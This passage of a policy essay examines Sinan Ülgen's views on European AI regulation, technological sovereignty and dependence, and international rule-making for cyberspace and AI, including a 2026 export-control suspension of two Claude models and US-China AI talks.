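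That figure supports her argument because it predates the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The burden of complying with the Act cannot explain a gap that was already so wide, though the GDPR or fear of the coming law may have contributed. But Draghi himself blamed restrictive and inconsistent regulation for much of Europe's weakness. Csernatoni also concedes that Europe's reputation for strict rules deters founders and investors "whether justified or not". If the reputation alone does damage, telling investors that the Act leaves most systems unregulated will not be enough to bring them back.

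Neither side has much direct evidence, because the duties they argue about most do not apply yet. The critics' complaint about missing standards is the best documented, and it supports a delay. It gives less support to Raposo's larger claim that the duties are excessive, which would be easier to judge once companies have tried to meet them.

Ülgen's remarks fall between the two positions. He agrees with the critics that European regulation raises costs, but like Csernatoni he treats its public aims as genuine. His call for more urgency over the political effects of AI is closer to her position, but it concerns openness and education, which a government could promote while cutting other regulatory duties. He has not said whether he supports the amendments or regrets the loss of the liability directive. Csernatoni thanks him for comments on drafts of her paper, but that does not show whether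 he agreed with it.

### Revenue, power and dependence

Momtaz also asked why the EU needed sovereignty over generative AI when the United States was an ally. Ülgen gave two reasons. The first is economic, since whoever has the companies that make the big AI tools keeps the revenue. The second is that some technologies, especially AI, "can be weaponized", because governments increasingly see AI as a source of hard power.

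Europe needs companies that can compete with American ones in selling AI to keep the revenue, but to be safe from pressure it needs models that keep working even when a foreign government wants them to stop. A successful European company may not provide that. Winter-Levy explained on the same podcast that American firms design essentially all of the most advanced AI chips, that TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and that the Biden administration's last plan for controlling chip exports also covered Europe. A commercially successful European developer could therefore still depend on Washington for its next generation of hardware.

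The second ground was tested in June 2026, when an American export-control order led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend two of its models for all users. European customers lost access because of a decision made in Washington, the kind of exposure Ülgen had described 14 months earlier.

The suspension is weaker evidence that the United States would use AI against Europe. In his later work on trade, Ülgen separates a country's capability to do harm from its intent, and the suspension shows only the capability. Anthropic's American users also lost the two models, so the episode looks more like a side effect of security policy than like pressure on an ally. A European company that had built a product on one of the models would still have lost access to it, whatever the intent.

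The suspension also shows which remedies would work. Running an American company's model in a European data centre would not help if the company could still switch it off. Akkaya and Ülgen make a similar argument about foreign-run servers in Ankara. A second supplier would help, but if it were also American, the US government could restrict it too. A model whose weights a European operator already held would be safer. The episode does not support the revenue argument, and stricter regulation would not have kept the models running.

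Full independence would be very expensive. Csernatoni cites an estimate by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, of €300 billion over ten years for the whole range of digital technology, from battery materials to business software. Ülgen did not give a figure on the podcast or say how much independence would be enough.

His fullest answer to that question concerns goods. In *From Trade Dependence to Geopolitical Leverage*, Ülgen (2026) scored more than 5,000 products that the EU imports on two indices from 0 to 1. The first combines six indicators, such as the largest supplier's share and the volatility of imports, to measure how exposed the supply is. The second combines five, including how competitive EU producers are and how many other countries export the product, to estimate how hard the supply would be to replace. He compared 2019 with 2024 to see which goods had become riskier.

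Much of the technology Europeans use every day proved hard to replace. Counting trade between member states as imports, China supplied 54.5 percent of the EU's imported computers, 52.8 percent of its lithium-ion batteries and 40.7 percent of its smartphones. Other EU countries supplied 35, 38.8 and 32.4 percent, respectively. Ülgen warns that the shares for EU countries overstate Europe's own capacity, because some of the goods originally came from China or were made in Chinese-owned factories inside the EU.

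Batteries, with imports worth $47.6 billion, were the largest item among the products that went from fairly safe in 2019 to both exposed and hard to replace in 2024. But Ülgen is more worried about 267 products that still looked secure in 2024 although fewer countries supplied them. Network equipment, electric motors and some data-processing machines accounted for $76.4 billion of imports in this group. He thinks governments are already dealing with the obvious risks and may notice these too late. His reasoning is sensible, but a comparison of just two years, one on each side of the pandemic, cannot show whether the change will last.

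He estimated intent from votes in the UN General Assembly from 2020 to 2025, which placed the United States among the EU's close and reliable partners and China among the distant ones. But most of those votes predate Trump's second term, and Ülgen does not rely on the result alone. He calls the United States the EU's "most paradoxical" partner because it anchors European supply chains while its politics and trade policy grow less predictable.

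The paper does not discuss AI models, and its method could not have detected the June suspension, because access to a chatbot or a cloud service does not pass through customs. Trade figures also record where a chip was made rather than whose designs and export rules govern its sale. As a result, Ülgen finds that Europe depends on the United States for energy and on China for technology. For AI models, however, Draghi's report, as Csernatoni cites it, traces 73 percent of the foundational models developed since 2017 to the United States and 15 percent to China.

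His policy advice applies to AI better than his figures do. He rejects self-sufficiency as unrealistic and recommends protecting only those imports whose loss would affect the wider economy, by finding other suppliers, holding stocks and supporting domestic industry. For AI, this would mean identifying the hospitals, banks and ministries that could not work without a particular foreign model and securing substitutes for them first. Stockpiling would be unusually cheap, since an operator with a licence and enough chips can store a copy of a model's weights. However, the copy would soon be outdated, and the owners of the most advanced American models do not release their weights.

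## Who should set international rules, and the part of democracies

A stored copy of a model's weights may protect a European hospital from a foreign export order, but changing how governments treat one another takes international rules. Ülgen has written about who should make them since 2016, though mostly for cyberspace, trade and online speech. He first argued that the United States and the EU should lead. By 2022 he was paying more attention to countries that had no part in writing the rules they live under. In January 2025 he warned of a contest between democratic and illiberal states to shape opinion through AI, but he proposed no treaty or international body to manage it.

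### Transatlantic leadership for cyberspace

Ülgen (2016), in *Cyberspace and the World Order*, blamed weak international rules for the digital world partly on a lack of American and European leadership. As precedents for such leadership, he cited the postwar trading system, which liberal Western states set up together, and the climate rules on which Europe led, which "succeeded only after the United States affirmed its backing". The climate example is weaker now that Donald Trump has twice withdrawn the United States from the Paris Agreement.

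In *Governing Cyberspace*, the longer report that the Carnegie Endowment published four days later, Ülgen looked for subjects on which the US and the EU agreed or might soon agree. He recommended five measures and scored each for how likely the two were to converge on it and how much their agreement would matter to the rest of the world. The scores are his own judgement, and he does not explain how he reached them.

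| Measure | Whom it would bind | First step | Likelihood of US-EU agreement | Global impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct on access to online data | Government agencies, large internet companies and data handlers | A joint US-EU code | Medium | High |
| Limits on exporting surveillance technology to illiberal regimes | Exporters | A code drafted in existing US-EU dialogues | High | High |
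| New agreement to prevent cybercrime | States that join | Help countries detect and trace attacks | Medium | High |
| Trade penalties for economic cyberespionage | Those who profit from the stolen secrets | Raise it in talks on trade in services | High | Medium |
| Stronger cyberdeterrence, including offensive capabilities | NATO members | A new mandate at NATO's 2016 summit | Medium | High |

Apart from the NATO measure, the plan was for Washington and Brussels to agree first and then win over other governments. Winning them over on the trade penalties could be hard, because changing World Trade Organization (WTO) rules requires the consent of every member, including any country that profits from the spying.

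Events have since tested two of the five measures fairly clearly. NATO recognised cyberspace as a domain of military operations in July 2016, as Ülgen had suggested that January. The UN General Assembly adopted a multilateral convention on cybercrime in December 2024, but it came about by nearly the opposite route from the one he proposed, starting with a Russian resolution that the United States and EU countries voted against.

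His scores also show that the two partners could lead on few issues. He rated freer data flows across borders as high in impact but unlikely, because Europe and America disagreed about privacy. He thought they would readily agree to give other countries more say in running the internet, for example by strengthening the governments' committee at ICANN, the organisation that manages domain names. But he rated the global impact of this as low.

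Ülgen's best reason for wanting democracies to organise comes from the dispute over ICANN. China and Russia wanted governments alone to run the internet, while the United States and the EU defended an arrangement in which companies, academics and user groups also take part. By Ülgen's account, at a 2012 UN telecommunications conference in Dubai, 89 countries backed proposals to extend a binding treaty to the internet and 55 resisted. The proposals failed, but a simple vote of all states might well have given governments more control over what their citizens do online.

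But Mexico, South Korea and Turkey also backed the proposals, so the two camps did not divide neatly into democracies and autocracies. Ülgen observed "a lack of overlap even among liberal democracies" on cyberspace.

The Carnegie Endowment acknowledges at the front of *Governing Cyberspace* that Microsoft supported its publication. Some of Ülgen's positions, especially his criticism of laws that make companies store data locally, suit a large American cloud provider. He took a similar position on local storage ten years later in his paper with Akkaya, so it may simply be what he thinks. He also criticised big platforms for removing posts under vague and inconsistent rules.

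### The countries that take the rules

*Rewiring Globalization* (Ülgen, Inan and colleagues, 2022) collects views from the United States, Europe, Latin America, India, Russia, Africa and China on trade, data and technology, finance, tax and climate. Ülgen wrote the last chapter alone, the first with Ceylan Inan, and the one on Europe with Richard Youngs, a Carnegie Europe colleague who works on democracy.

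Ülgen and Inan ask who makes the rules and what makes them legitimate. They answer that private companies, technical committees and policymakers in a few advanced economies write most of the rules for technology, which developing countries then adopt. Developing countries that want access to the European market copy the EU's data protection law. Trying something very different risks driving away foreign technology companies, since most developing countries are negligible markets for them.

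In this argument, Ülgen and Inan treat AI as a source of economic power. They write that the data economy, and AI in particular, "inherently favors the first movers", because innovation depends on processing ever larger amounts of data. They expect poorer countries to find it harder and harder to compete with American and Chinese companies, and want rules that narrow the gap.

In 2016 Ülgen cited the trading system as a precedent, presenting it as a success of Western leadership. But in 2022 he and Inan wrote that industries in rich countries had gained from "global rules and trade deals designed in their favor". Both descriptions can be true, but a government that accepts the second has little reason to welcome Western leadership again on technology.

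In 2019 Japan launched the Osaka Track with the EU and the United States to hold talks on digital trade rules. Fifty countries signed its declaration, but India, Indonesia and South Africa stayed out, arguing that such rules belonged in multilateral negotiations. Russia has sided with China in wanting each state to control the internet within its borders.

In the chapter on China, Minghao Zhao and his co-authors report a fear among Chinese scholars of "clubification", in which countries must adopt either American-led or European data rules or risk exclusion from the global data network. These scholars want the UN to lead instead. But Zhao and his co-authors also conclude that Beijing puts the ruling party's political priorities first when it governs digital technology, and has shown little interest in fitting its rules to international norms. A call for shared rule-making is less convincing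 from a government that does not intend to change its own rules.

Ülgen and Youngs write that the internet is splitting into regional models and that the EU has helped to speed this up. They list the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for a law on AI among the EU's measures. They think European technology policy combines "healthy concerns" about social and security effects with a habit of protecting European commercial interests. They made this joint judgement about European technology policy as a whole, two years before lawmakers adopted the AI Act, so we cannot infer from it what Ülgen thinks of the Act itself.

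In his own chapter, Ülgen sorts the five subjects by how far countries have converged. He finds the most agreement on tax and finance, and much less on data and technology, where the United States prioritizes markets, the EU privacy, and China state control. But he sees two cases of "successful Western leadership" there. Dozens of countries have modelled their privacy laws on the EU's, and American and European competition authorities have shown others how to restrain dominant technology companies.

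The last chapter thus treats the spread of the EU's privacy law as a success, while the first treats it as a sign of dependence. A law can be well made and still leave the countries that copy it with no say in its content. Ülgen does not say whether the quality of a law matters more than having a say in it, although who should write the next set of rules largely depends on the answer.

Ülgen proposes a high-level commission on globalization, development and equity, modeled on the 2006 Commission on Growth and Development. Several governments, a private foundation and the World Bank backed that commission, and its members came from developing countries. The new body would review existing proposals across these fields and look for ways to make their results fairer. This would give poorer countries a larger role in the analysis, but the commission would have no power to make rules, and the governments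 that now write them could ignore its advice.

### Instagram and the limits of shared values

Ülgen's emphasis has changed more clearly on online speech. In *Governing Cyberspace* he wrote that the UN's human rights agreements already protected free expression online, and that the main problem was governments that restricted it. He also noted, with apparent approval, that Facebook, Twitter and YouTube closed the accounts of groups on the US State Department's list of terrorist organisations.

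That kind of policy was at the centre of Turkey's dispute with Instagram in August 2024, when Ülgen took the complaint of Western bias seriously. A government can accept the principle of free expression and still reject Washington's list of exceptions. A joint US-EU rule would not have helped, because Turkey objected to a position on Hamas that Washington and Brussels already shared.

The same difficulty appears in his January 2025 paper on AI. Ülgen uses the Italian philosopher Antonio Gramsci's term "cultural hegemony" to describe how language models spread the norms of technologically advanced societies to everyone else. This worry applies to American models at least as much as to Chinese ones, which complicates his warning about a race with illiberal regimes. An alliance of democracies might counter Chinese or Russian propaganda, but it could also strengthen the dominance of the countries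 whose norms already spread most widely.

The paper does not settle who should set international rules, and none of its remedies requires an international agreement. These remedies could help a Turkish reader notice an American slant as well as a Chinese one, which is an advantage over an approach that starts by dividing countries into camps.

### A different forum for each subject

Ülgen came closest to reconciling leadership by democracies with rules for everyone in his June 2016 article on cyberspace. He argued that the right forum depends on the subject. Almost every state has joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas the EU first set carbon limits for its own members, then helped extend commitments to the world. For cyberspace, he thought that running the internet and taxing online trade needed global rules from the start, but that security needed a more selective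 approach, beginning with agreements between pairs of states.

His example was the September 2015 agreement in which the United States and China promised not to harm each other's cybersecurity, including by stealing commercial secrets. Britain signed a similar agreement with China the next month, and in November the G20 countries jointly committed to restraint. In *Governing Cyberspace* he recommended the same method for cyberwar, where he thought a general consensus unlikely. The United States could hold separate talks with China and Russia on which targets to leave alone, such as power grids, air traffic control and financial systems.

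Ülgen deliberately varies his answer on who should set international rules according to the subject. This is sensible, because countries that cannot agree on censorship may still agree not to attack each other's power stations. It also explains how he could call for Western leadership in one text and worry about excluded countries in another. But he gives no general test for deciding which forum suits which subject, and governments have not always used the forum he preferred. He considered the WTO the most suitable place to set rules for taxing online trade, but the 2021 deal on taxing multinational and digital companies came through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries that had brought others into its talks.

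He also thought a strong transatlantic partnership would help in every forum, but his best example does not support this, because the United States and China reached their 2015 agreement without the EU. The agreement also did not hold very well, since by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

### What this would mean for AI

Ülgen has not applied this scheme to AI, so applying it there is an inference. Military uses and dangerous accidents look most like his security cases, which would suggest talks between the United States and China, the two countries with the most capable systems. The political slant of chatbots fits none of his forums well. A UN body that includes China would have to decide how a model may describe Taiwan. A body of democracies could avoid that argument but would have no authority over the Chinese chatbot Doubao.

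Anders Fogh Rasmussen, who chose Ülgen for his NATO expert group, favours a technology alliance of democracies. The practical case for one is that a small group of rich democracies controls much of the world's chip supply and buys much of its software. They could agree faster than nearly 200 governments, and they would not have to give up free expression to get China's signature.

The Paris AI summit of February 2025 was a setback for this idea. France, other EU countries, India and China endorsed its closing declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The declaration was non-binding, so China's support does not show that it shares French views on AI. But the American refusal shows that the most powerful members of an alliance of democracies would not necessarily agree. Ülgen's 2016 plan has the same weakness, since it depends on the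 United States and the EU wanting roughly the same rules.

In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick argued that AI was more likely to be governed by many overlapping institutions than by a single world body. This is close to Ülgen's view of cyberspace in June 2016, and it describes the present mixture of EU law, international summits and bilateral talks fairly well. The drawback is that a government facing several weak institutions can choose the least demanding one.

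A gloomier view is that closed technology blocs are replacing common rules altogether, much as the Chinese scholars feared for data. American export controls on AI chips support this view, as does the order that cut European users off from two Claude models in June 2026. However, the United States and China, which would lead such blocs, have since begun to talk. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026).

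Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

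These talks fit Ülgen's 2016 account of security rules better than they fit an alliance of democracies. But they are at an earlier stage than the 2015 agreement on cyberespionage, which at least set out what each side promised. If they produce a real agreement, other countries may adopt it, as the G20 did with the cyberespionage agreement in 2015. India, Turkey and the EU would then be adopting rules that the US and China drafted without them, which is what Ülgen and Inan objected to in 2022.
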